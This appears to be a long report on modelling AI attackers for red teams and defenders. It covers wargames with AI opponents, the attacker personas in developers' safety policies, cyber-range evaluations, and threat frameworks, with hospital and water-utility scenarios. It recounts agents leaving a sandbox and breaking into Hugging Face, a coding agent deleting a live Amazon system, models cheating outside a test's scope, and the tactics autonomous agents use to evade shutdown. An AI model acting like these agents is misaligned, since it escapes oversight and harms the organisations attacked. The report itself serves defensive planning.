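Wargamers have also used computers to play the opponent. In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

The program often flew straight at its opponent and fired its gun as the two aircraft closed. American pilots do not practise this attack because training rules forbid it, since a slight error would kill both pilots. The program had learned from an enormous number of simulated fights, in which a collision only lost it the round. A human pilot playing the enemy would have followed the training rules from habit, so the defending pilot would never have faced the tactic.

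The simulation also helped the program by giving it the other aircraft's exact position at every moment, which no real pilot has. The result raises the same difficulty as the sinking of Blue's fleet in 2002. A surprising move may reveal something about the opponent or only about the simulator, and the controllers have to investigate which before dismissing it.

Language models can play opponents who negotiate, threaten and bluff. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated the teams' decisions. The experts and models broadly agreed about what to do but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with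 each other far too easily. Describing the players in the prompt as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to create an opponent by putting a persona in a prompt. Balassone and colleagues had a similar problem in their hacking experiment, where agents with different personas behaved much alike. Newer models may follow personas better, but a red team should test this, for example by having the same model play the game with opposite personas.

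In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to surrender or meet its opponent's demands, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

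Payne's games are a small sample, no people played the same crises for comparison, and no real cities were at risk. The effect of the deadline is the most useful finding for a red team, because it means a rule chosen for the organisers' convenience can change how warlike an AI opponent appears. A team should run the game with and without a deadline before judging how warlike a model is.

These experiments are usually read as tests of whether a model can stand in for a person. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explicitly tested this. Using a game about a conflict between NATO and Russia in the Arctic, it examined whether an AI-powered adversary could pursue consistent aims over several turns, combine military and other means, and stay within limits on escalation, and whether experts would find its behaviour realistic.

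It makes sense to judge an AI playing Russia by whether experts recognise its behaviour. If the opponent is itself an AI, the same standard would reward a player for behaving like a human and penalise the moves that a defender most needs to see. The differences that Lamparth and colleagues found between models and experts suggest that each is an imperfect substitute for the other.

### Who should play an AI opponent?

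In some exercises, nobody plays the AI. RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with participants acting as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommending how the government should respond to a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). A report on another scenario in the same series on advanced AI describes a simulated national security adviser who leads the participants through each crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). This format suits a study of how officials decide, but it can show less about how an AI would react to their decisions, because no participant has the job of making the AI succeed.

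The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs tabletop exercises in which one person plays the AI systems while others play governments and companies. A human player can invent a plan, respond to what the others do and explain the reasoning afterwards. But the player is also prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming that the AI would think as a human does, and can act in only one place at a time.

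A language model is an obvious choice to play such an opponent, and it might be the same model an attacker would use. It can play the same game 100 times, which shows how much the outcome depends on luck. But it might describe taking over a server in a wargame when it would fail to do so on a real network. An umpire who accepts such descriptions will overrate the model's abilities.

If one model plays both sides, the copies share blind spots and may overlook the same route of attack. This would be a mechanical form of mirror-imaging, and nobody would notice it from the record of the game. The organisers can reduce the risk by using different models and having a person look for routes that neither side tried.

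A fixed set of rules can represent an opponent's speed and numbers exactly, and participants can inspect it. Like a script in adversary emulation, it is repeatable but cannot produce a move its designers did not think of.

The best arrangement is probably a mix of methods. Tests on a cyber range can supply the odds that an agent succeeds at each task. A language model can propose moves, a human expert can add others, and the rules then determine what happens. The expert should also advise the umpire on whether a move is possible, but not on whether it is in character.

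Rules can also give a human player some of the abilities that people lack:

| What the player must represent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Acting in many places at once | The player writes an order for every group of instances, and the umpire resolves them all before the defenders move |
| Speed | Every decision costs the defenders time on the game clock, and the attacker gets all the tries that fit into it |
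| Thousands of attempts | The umpire works out the chance of at least one success and rolls the dice once |
| Shared memory | The attacking players see one common board, while the defenders have to telephone each other |
| A new instance with no memory | A replacement player takes over after reading only the notes on the board |
| Uneven skills | A card gives the odds for each task, and the player may not use common sense to make up for the weak ones |

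At the hospital, the game might begin on a Saturday evening with 20 instances attacking the scanners' maintenance program. The managers need an hour to reach each other and agree to disconnect the scanners. If each try takes three minutes, the instances can make 400 tries in that time. With a 0.5% chance of success per try, the attacker has an 87% chance of getting in before the managers act. The umpire rolls two ten-sided dice to produce a number from 1 to 100, and the attack succeeds on 87 or less.

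This calculation treats every try as independent. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that all the instances share a blind spot and can never get in, the umpire first tosses a coin to decide whether they do, which lowers the attacker's chance to about 43%. The umpire must not toss again an hour later, because more time does not remove a blind spot. If the managers had given a night nurse authority to disconnect the scanners within six minutes, the attacker would have had only 40 tries and an 18% chance without the coin toss, or 9% with it.

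The numbers in such a game are only as good as the tests behind them, but they are easy to change. The hospital can replay the same evening with a faster attacker or a slower manager and see which of its decisions still work. If the attacker wins in the first ten minutes, the umpire should record that as the result before resetting the game so that play can continue.

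## What kind of attacker do AI evaluations assume?

The best source for the odds in a wargame against an AI attacker is usually an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do. AI developers and governments run evaluations mainly to decide whether a model is safe to release. The designers choose what the attacker knows, how much it can spend, how many tries it gets and whether anyone fights back. They often don't explain these choices, even though a different choice can turn a failure into a success.

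### The people in safety policies

Many AI developers publish a safety policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The developer promises to add safeguards or restrict access if a model crosses a threshold. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of 12 developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Most of the descriptions are of a kind of person, as these examples show.

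| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | No attacker described |
| G42 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
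| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor"; "an existing expert" | "a low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors; "an expert" | "professional hackers" |

Some developers, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no attacker in either field. Zhang objects that labels such as "well-resourced" often have no definition, so two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Developers revise their policies often, so some of the wording may have changed since April.

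These policies use personas to assess whether a model would let a certain kind of person do something they could not do before. A model that helps novices is alarming because novices far outnumber experts. This reasoning holds as long as the person does most of the work. But if a novice and an expert each tell an agent to reach the hospital's backups and then leave it to run, the hospital faces much the same attack from both.

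OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on an attacker persona. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Meta's policy covers whether a model could much more quickly or cheaply find flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Meta uses the experts as a measure of difficulty and does not assume they are the attackers.

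### Six attributes when labour is computing

Security specialists also want clearer descriptions of the opponent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked ways to improve AI security. They placed standards for red teaming matched to particular adversaries second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

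Zhang's six attributes each have four or five tiers. The last column of the table lists what each attribute can still indicate if the attacker uses AI agents.

| Attribute | From the lowest tier to the highest | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into a chatbot; makes breakthroughs in AI | Still matters, but anyone can download a good scaffold |
| Knowledge of the subject | None; intuitive mastery | Matters less if the model has the knowledge |
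| Organisation | One to four people; an institution of 100 or more | No longer shows how much work the attacker can do |
| Infrastructure | Consumer devices; large private facilities | Shows whether a supplier can cut the attacker off |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Measures labour as well as equipment |
| Time | Under 24 hours; over six months | Mixes hours of work with days on the calendar |

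Of Zhang's criteria for ranking attackers, organisation loses the most meaning when the attacker uses AI agents. Zhang includes it because a large group can divide work among specialists, carry on after failures, pass on what it learns and run several projects at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of this through their message board, yet one person with similar agents would be in the lowest tier for organisation. The number of people still matters for work that agents cannot do, such as entering a building.

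Money becomes more informative, but the tiers need to be reinterpreted. Zhang based them partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Those costs presumably excluded the plotters' own labor. At $18 an hour, the rate for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, $50,000 buys about 2,800 hours of an agent's work, more than most people work in a year. The same money buys more hours whenever the price of computing falls, so a tier in dollars should come with a date and an estimate of what the money buys.

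Time is harder to interpret, because 100 instances of an agent can finish 1,000 hours of work in ten hours if they can divide it among themselves. Zhang's tiers for cyberattacks use the time intruders spent in a network before being detected, a median of 14 days in 2025, as a rough substitute for how long attackers plan and work. The ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than ten hours, which would wrongly put it in the lowest tier, "Impulsive". Calendar time still limits an attacker who has to wait for something, such as a supplier's trust.

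One of Zhang's examples shows how the attributes interact. A criminal group of five people has between $50,000 and $1 million, and up to a week for its attack. At $18 an hour per instance, it could run between 17 and 330 instances continuously for the week, but its organisation would still be rated at the second lowest of five levels.

Zhang distinguishes between attackers who own their infrastructure and those who depend on someone else's. A group that rents a commercial model can lose its account during an attack, as GTG-1002 did, but no provider can cut off a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

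### Three designs, three attackers

Evaluators test for misuse mainly with automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift trials. Some automated tests are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions written by virologists about practical laboratory problems. A model that answers them well could advise someone who has a laboratory and is willing to do the work.

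In other automated tests, the model acts as an agent, and the attacker is the model plus the scaffold and budget that the testers provide. A poor scaffold therefore represents an attacker who won't improve it. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models, so the original ranking was of little use for judging the threat from an attacker who could write or download one.

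In expert red teaming, specialists use the model as they see fit, playing a skilled attacker who stays in charge. Zhang warns that the results depend on who the specialists are and what resources they have. The experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found that it made research faster but did not produce truly new ideas. An expert who gives the model one small job at a time may never find out what it would do with the whole task.

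An uplift trial compares the results of people given access to AI with those of a similar group without it. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. All the participants were novices in biology. One group could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini Deep Research, while the other could only search the internet. The group with AI was about four times as accurate on tasks that tested knowledge of biosecurity.

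A fourfold rise in accuracy could be from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, so the ratio alone does not show how dangerous the participants became. Knowing the right answer is also different from carrying out a procedure in a laboratory. But because the trial compares similar people with and without AI, it does measure the effect that many safety policies are concerned with.

An uplift trial is less suitable for an AI opponent that works alone. The novice in the trial may ask the wrong questions or ignore good advice, so the trial can find little uplift from a model that would have succeeded without the novice. An uplift trial would suit Colin if he used only a chatbot. A gang that leaves the attack to agents calls for an automated test in which the model receives only a goal. If a professional hacker joins the gang to advise its agents, the closest match is expert red teaming in which the expert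 steps in only when the agents get stuck.

### How token budgets affect the results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which resemble a real attack more closely than questions or short exercises do. On a range called The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

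Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the equipment, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. AISI reported that a newer version later completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck with so few attempts, but the newer version's completions of Cooling Tower showed that the earlier failure there was not a lasting limit.

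A token budget limits an AI model much as the ten-day limit did the hospital's testers. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI, working with Irregular, found that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI then tried different budgets on seven sets of tasks, from hacking to healthcare. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with some of the biggest gains in hacking and software development. Newer models benefited most, so a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

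### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range, unlike The Last Ones, had no deliberately planted way in.

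*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate groups of Windows accounts and machines for a company's offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software ran on the machines. Each agent started on a computer with access to the network but had no password for the company's Windows systems. Its one goal was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, and it received no advice on how to do this.

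| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 that finished | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. All 12 runs succeeded, which is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

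GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens, a limit it has used in other cyber tests, it would probably have recorded 12 failures. The model could then have seemed harmless solely because of the token limit.

In terms of Zhang's attributes, the attacker in this test needs less than $1,000, usually less than a day, no colleagues, and no knowledge of hacking beyond what it takes to state the goal. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level. Few of the personas in the safety policies would have helped anyone anticipate such an attacker, since they link serious attacks to skill or wealth.

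### Conditions that real attackers would not have

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, but an ordinary customer would face them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate does not give the chance that a real attacker would finish an attack, because an attack takes many requests and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

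A test without safeguards represents an attacker who has stolen the model or found a reliable way round its refusals. It may eventually also represent anyone who can download an equally capable open-weight model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months. The hospital therefore needs results with safeguards on to estimate today's risk from OpenAI's customers, and results with safeguards off to plan for later years.

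Zero Energy also had no security staff, and no person or AI to respond to alerts. The Last Ones was even easier, with no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Such tests measure whether an agent can complete an attack if nobody interrupts it. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder in each hour. An attack that lasts 15.4 hours would then go uninterrupted 45% of the time, and one that lasts 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but against a defended network the faster one could be four times as likely to succeed.

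Some evidence suggests that active defenders would make a difference. In tests on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, agents left warning signs when they faced defences, and their results varied widely between runs. These tests date from June, before the release of the Astra models, so they may underestimate current agents.

Other conditions helped the agents on Zero Energy. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

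But some features of the range may have made the attack harder than a real one. It had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems, while hospitals usually have many of both. Nobody advised the agents, and AISI noted that a human adviser, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve the results. The test also doesn't cover cloud services, which most organisations depend on, because the company kept everything on its own premises.

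Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. The model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the router mistake gave AISI's agents extra access. But it does make Zero Energy weak evidence about the best-defended networks.

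Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a fair success. AISI defines cheating as acting outside the scope of the test, and found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it. An agent that gets the answer by attacking the test equipment has not shown that it could complete the intended attack. A red team should still record such attempts, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within the scope. The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents looking for a way round a test. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any evaluation a less certain guide to real attacks.

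### One try, five or a hundred

Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks a model completes at least once in *k* tries. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better matches the time and money an attacker has. Suppose each try against a well-defended network costs $168 and takes 15.4 hours, as on Zero Energy, but succeeds only 2% of the time.

| Measure | Chance of at least one success | Cost | Time, one try after another |
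|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | $168 | 15 hours |
| pass@5 | 10% | $840 | 3 days |
| pass@100 | 87% | $16,800 | 9 weeks |

An attacker with $1,000 can afford five tries but not 100. Colin's gang, with a few thousand dollars for each target, can afford more than five but fewer than 100. An evaluator who publishes only pass@1 has assumed, perhaps unintentionally, an attacker who spends $168 and then gives up. The time in the last column falls to 15 hours if the attacker runs all 100 tries at once, although that many simultaneous intrusions would be easy to detect.

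Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe three tests of exploit writing with very different limits. ExploitBench gives a model three tries of 300 turns at each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each. SCONE-bench, which simulates thefts of cryptocurrency, counts the best of eight tries. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 program for 21 of the 41 flaws, but this total combines two versions of the test. In one, the scaffold prompts a model that stops early to use the rest of its turns. A real operator could easily do the same, so this version better imitates a persistent attacker.

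How an evaluation defines success matters as much as the number of tries it allows. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw in 157 tasks and by any route in 226. The first figure is useful to researchers testing whether the model can exploit a particular flaw, but the second matters more to defenders because an intruder can use any flaw that works.

Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may have only one chance to use an exploit on a real target, because a failed attempt can crash the program or reveal the attack. Reliability is therefore valuable. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

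The right number of tries to measure can therefore change during an attack. An agent with a copy of the scanners' maintenance program can practise on it hundreds of times without anyone at the hospital noticing, but it may get only one try at the real scanners. An evaluator could measure the practice stage with pass@100, since pass@1 alone would underestimate the attacker's ability to develop the exploit. The evaluator could then test the finished exploit once on a fresh copy, because pass@100 alone would hide the risk that it fails on the real scanners.

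### Measuring tasks by human hours

Many evaluators also compare different kinds of tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours. AISI also grades shorter tasks by the experience they require, from apprentice level (less than a year in the field) to expert level (ten years or more). It found that models advanced from apprentice tasks in 2023 to their first expert tasks in 2025.

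A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured in the hours a human would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that leading models' time horizon for hacking, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth in a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

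Human hours are popular because they give a single number that people outside the field can understand and researchers can track over many years. They also seem to be related to how difficult a task is for a model. The Decoder reports that tasks that take human experts longer also require more tokens from AI.

But two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Searching a stolen email archive is long but simple work that many instances can share, so human hours would overstate its difficulty. Most of the professionals in the university test managed to use TinyPilot but ARTEMIS did not, and human hours would understate the difficulty of that task.

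An average can hide the same unevenness. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for attacking simulated networks and 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% for evading defences. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%, so the newer model was better at breaking in but barely better at staying hidden. If someone combined these scores into one time horizon, the hospital would learn that the attacker was stronger, but not that its alarms might still catch it.

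The reliability figure is ambiguous too. A model that completes 80% of four-hour tasks may fail one time in five on every task, or it may always fail on the same fifth of them. Extra tries help an attacker only in the first case. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need results from repeated tries at each task and a description of each task.

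## What could replace the human persona in a threat model?

Testers use a persona partly to decide what to leave out. At the hospital, they skipped whatever they thought Colin, their imagined gang member, would not bother to try. No organisation can test everything, so a threat model without a persona needs another rule for when to stop.

People in four fields already describe opponents without giving them a biography. Cryptographers specify an opponent's computing power and what it can see. Nuclear regulators list the people, weapons and equipment that a site must withstand. Intelligence analysts record four features of each intrusion. Researchers who study autonomous hacking list what an agent would need in order to keep running.

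### Cryptography: limits on computing and access

Cryptographers judge a cipher by imagining a game against an opponent:

1. They decide what counts as a win. In a common version, the opponent submits two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form and has to tell which it is.
2. They state the opponent's access. It may, for example, ask for the encryption of other messages under the same key.
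3. They limit its resources to *t* steps of computing and *q* requests.
4. They try to prove that no opponent within these limits can do much better than guess. The proof usually relies on an assumption, such as that some mathematical problem is hard.

If ε is the advantage over guessing that the designers will accept, the cipher is secure when the following holds for every opponent within the limits:

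**chance of winning ≤ 1/2 + ε**

Designers can turn such limits into practical rules. Some older ciphers encrypt data in blocks of 64 bits. Once a user has encrypted 34 gigabytes under one key, there is about a 39% chance that two encrypted blocks match by coincidence, which can reveal something about the messages. Users therefore have to change the key long before then, whether the eavesdropper is a student, a spy agency or 1,000 AI agents.

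This approach suits an AI attacker well. Extra copies of the attacker count as extra computing power, and patience makes no difference. The definition leaves out motive, so it covers both the hospital's appointment agent and Colin's gang.

Zhuo and colleagues partly replace the human persona in their work on AI hacking. They describe a skilled attacker limited mainly by human labour, and rule out the abilities of a state, new ways of breaking ciphers and privileged access to a company's systems. They still give the attacker a financial motive.

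A cipher has few inputs and outputs, so cryptographers can list everything an opponent may do with it. Nobody can do this for a water company with employees, suppliers and 20-year-old machines. Even with ciphers, attackers have used kinds of access that the designers left off the list. For example, they have worked out a key from the time a device takes to calculate.

A proof also covers every opponent within the limits, while a red team can run only the few agents it has. If those agents all fail, the company learns something about them but much less about other attackers with the same budget.

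### Nuclear security: a list that a site must withstand

Nuclear sites plan against a *design basis threat*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as a general description of the potential attackers a site must defend against "with high assurance". NRC regulations have included one since 1979. The public text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, land and water vehicles, vehicle bombs and an insider. It also lists "a cyber attack", without further detail.

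The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how a government can write its own version. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) begins with a national assessment covering at least 20 attributes of each adversary, including motive, persistence, numbers, weapons, computer skills and funding. Officials then carry out five tasks:

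1. Pick out the adversaries who could cause unacceptable harm and might intend to.
2. Group them into types and combine the attributes of each type.
3. Adjust the result for policy, for example by adding a margin for uncertainty or weighing the cost of protection against its benefits.
4. Tailor it to the site's location, design and working practices.
5. Consult the other authorities and the operators affected, after which the responsible authority makes the final decision.

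Officials ignore a site's existing defences when they judge what an adversary could do. Otherwise they might leave an attacker off the list because of a fence, and the operator might later remove the fence because no attacker on the list required it. Officials also decide which threats an operator shouldn't have to handle alone, and the government plans for those. A water company could likewise be required to stop agents with a stated budget, but rely on the state for help against a foreign intelligence service.

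The list's weakness is that officials base it on human groups. The IAEA advises them to choose a combination of attributes that could realistically occur in one adversary, rather than combine the most extreme attributes of several. That is sensible for people, but an official who followed this advice might reject an attacker with one member, less than $1,000 and the ability to take over a hardened network. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range make such an attacker plausible.

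The list also depends on what defenders can manage. A 2006 NRC document describes it as the features that private security forces "should reasonably" have to defend against. The list can also go out of date without anyone noticing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the American version in the 1990s assumed one team of three attackers, helped by an insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers attacked in four teams.

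### The Diamond Model: four features of an intrusion

The Diamond Model is a method for organising what analysts know about an intrusion. Its four corners are the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. Analysts fill in the corners they have evidence for and use them to investigate the others. For example, if two intrusions used the same server, the same group may be behind both.

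Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues applied the model to AI agents that nobody controls in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). They chose it because it concentrates on what analysts can observe and allows for gaps. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, open-source investigation and human rights. They left out agents directed by people, so their profiles fit the appointment agent but not the agents of Colin's gang.

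| Corner | An agent that escapes its developer | An agent that an institution installed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A model and its copies, traceable at first to the developer | Authorised software that goes beyond its intended role |
| Capability | Grows as the agent obtains more computing | Wide access, and convincing explanations for its decisions |
| Infrastructure | Rented or stolen computing, with copies stored elsewhere | The institution's own systems |
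| Victim | The developer, then cloud companies and the public | The institution, then those who depend on it |

Bollinger and colleagues cite a small real example of the installed agent. In December 2025, a coding agent fixing a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

They also list where the model fails. An escaped agent has no associates for analysts to trace, its aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able to see, and it may do in hours what takes people weeks. An installed agent involves no intrusion and perhaps no single incident to investigate, and its victim is also its operator. Investigators then have to judge whether the agent still serves the institution's interests, which is harder than finding an unauthorised login.

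Some of the specialists doubted the whole comparison with human attackers. One called it "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts who meet a new Russian-backed group can draw on decades of writing about Russia, but they have nothing similar for an escaped agent. Bollinger and colleagues accept this point for escaped agents but not for installed ones, which have a stated purpose, known access and a chain of people who are supposed to supervise them.

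The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in fits neither column neatly, because the agents had left their sandbox but were still running on OpenAI's computers. An analyst at Hugging Face could have filled in the victim, much of the capability and part of the infrastructure, but would have left the adversary corner empty or entered a mistaken guess about a criminal. Bollinger and colleagues had anticipated this problem, writing that investigators who usually ask "who?" would first have to ask "what?", since the same activity might come from a misbehaving agent, a person who had taken control of one, or normal operation in unusual conditions.

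The specialists also suggested signs of an agent at work, such as doing far more than a task requires, or using a state's level of skill for a trivial purpose like breaking into a company to get the answers to a test. These signs help defenders recognise an agent but do not help testers imitate one. The Diamond Model does not include a budget, a number of attempts or a time limit, so testers still need another way to decide when to stop.

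### Operational needs: what an agent must do to keep going

Any AI attacker needs a computer to run on, whatever its purpose. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used practical needs like this one to derive five tactics of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could conduct a whole campaign without human supervision. The last column gives examples of how defenders might use each need.

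| Tactic | What it involves | Opening for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Establish and maintain infrastructure | Computers for the model and the agents | A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so a copy inside a victim's network is conspicuous |
| Coordinate, command and control | Messages and shared memory | Find and cut the channel |
| Acquire computing and money | Renting, buying or stealing both | Check customers' identities and look for unusual bills |
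| Evade detection and shutdown | Hidden connections and spare copies | Share warnings between companies |
| Adapt and improve | More copies and better scaffolds | Remove footholds and change passwords, so that new copies gain less from old ones |

To apply the description, a planner goes through the tactics and writes down who meets each need. A gang might rent the computers and leave the rest to its agents. OpenAI supplied the computing without intending an attack, and the agents arranged their own coordination. Restricting the agents' message board did not stop them, but stopping the tests did.

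The description is less useful to an organisation under attack, because most of the openings are available to cloud companies, AI developers and governments. A water company, for example, cannot check the identity of another firm's customers.

The institute also relies on human groups to define its threshold. An agent counts only if it can match RAND's OC3, the level of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article the institute's researchers wrote for a wider audience in Just Security, puts the threshold at "roughly tens" of hackers and at least $1 million. That describes a different group, because $1 million is the maximum budget for OC3, not the minimum.

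An all-or-nothing threshold can also exclude a dangerous agent. Suppose a model can take over a company's network in a day for $168 but cannot rent a server by itself. The model would not meet the definition, yet a criminal could supply the server in a few minutes. Planners can avoid this by assessing each tactic separately instead of using a threshold.

### A water utility and two attackers

A planner can combine the four descriptions, since none is enough by itself. Cryptography supplies the limits on computing and access, and nuclear security supplies an agreed list with someone responsible for it. The Diamond Model is useful for the organisation's own agents. The list of operational needs shows what the attacker depends on.

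A real intrusion suggests what such a profile should contain. In January 2026 someone broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The break-in was part of the wider attack on Mexican public bodies, though officials dispute the scale of that attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules and kept revising it as parts failed.

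The intruder asked Claude to explore the office network and showed no interest in the equipment that runs the pumps. Claude found a gateway between the two, identified it as important and found that it had a single password. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, listed default passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control equipment.

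A hypothetical regional utility has 240 employees, 30 pumping stations and a similar gateway. The gateway shows managers the pump readings and can pass on some commands. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The utility first models a mid-level criminal group. Its six members can spend $20,000 and three weeks on each target. They know Windows networks well but have never worked with pumps. They want a ransom, so they will probably encrypt the billing system.

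It then models an AI attacker:

| Attribute | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Task | A person names the utility and tells the agents to take control of its most valuable system |
| Instances | 40, with a shared file of notes |
| Attempt budget | 400 hours of computing, or $7,200 at $18 an hour |
| Pace | Ten hours without a break, from 8 p.m. on a Saturday |
| Strong skills | Reading manuals and code, finding and exploiting flaws, testing passwords |
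| Weak skills | Staying unnoticed, telling real findings from false ones, any physical work |
| Access | The internet and one office worker's stolen password |
| Outside computing | A rented commercial model, which its supplier can cut off; in a second version, an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines |

The change of attacker alters most of the tests:

| Test | Criminal group | AI attacker | Change |
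|---|---|---|---|
| Infected USB sticks left in the car park | 20 sticks | None | Dropped, because nobody is there to leave them |
| Phishing emails | One round, 150 employees | Three rounds, all 240 employees | Repeated, with each round using what the last one revealed |
| Old passwords on the remote login page | 50 accounts | All 240 accounts | Extended |
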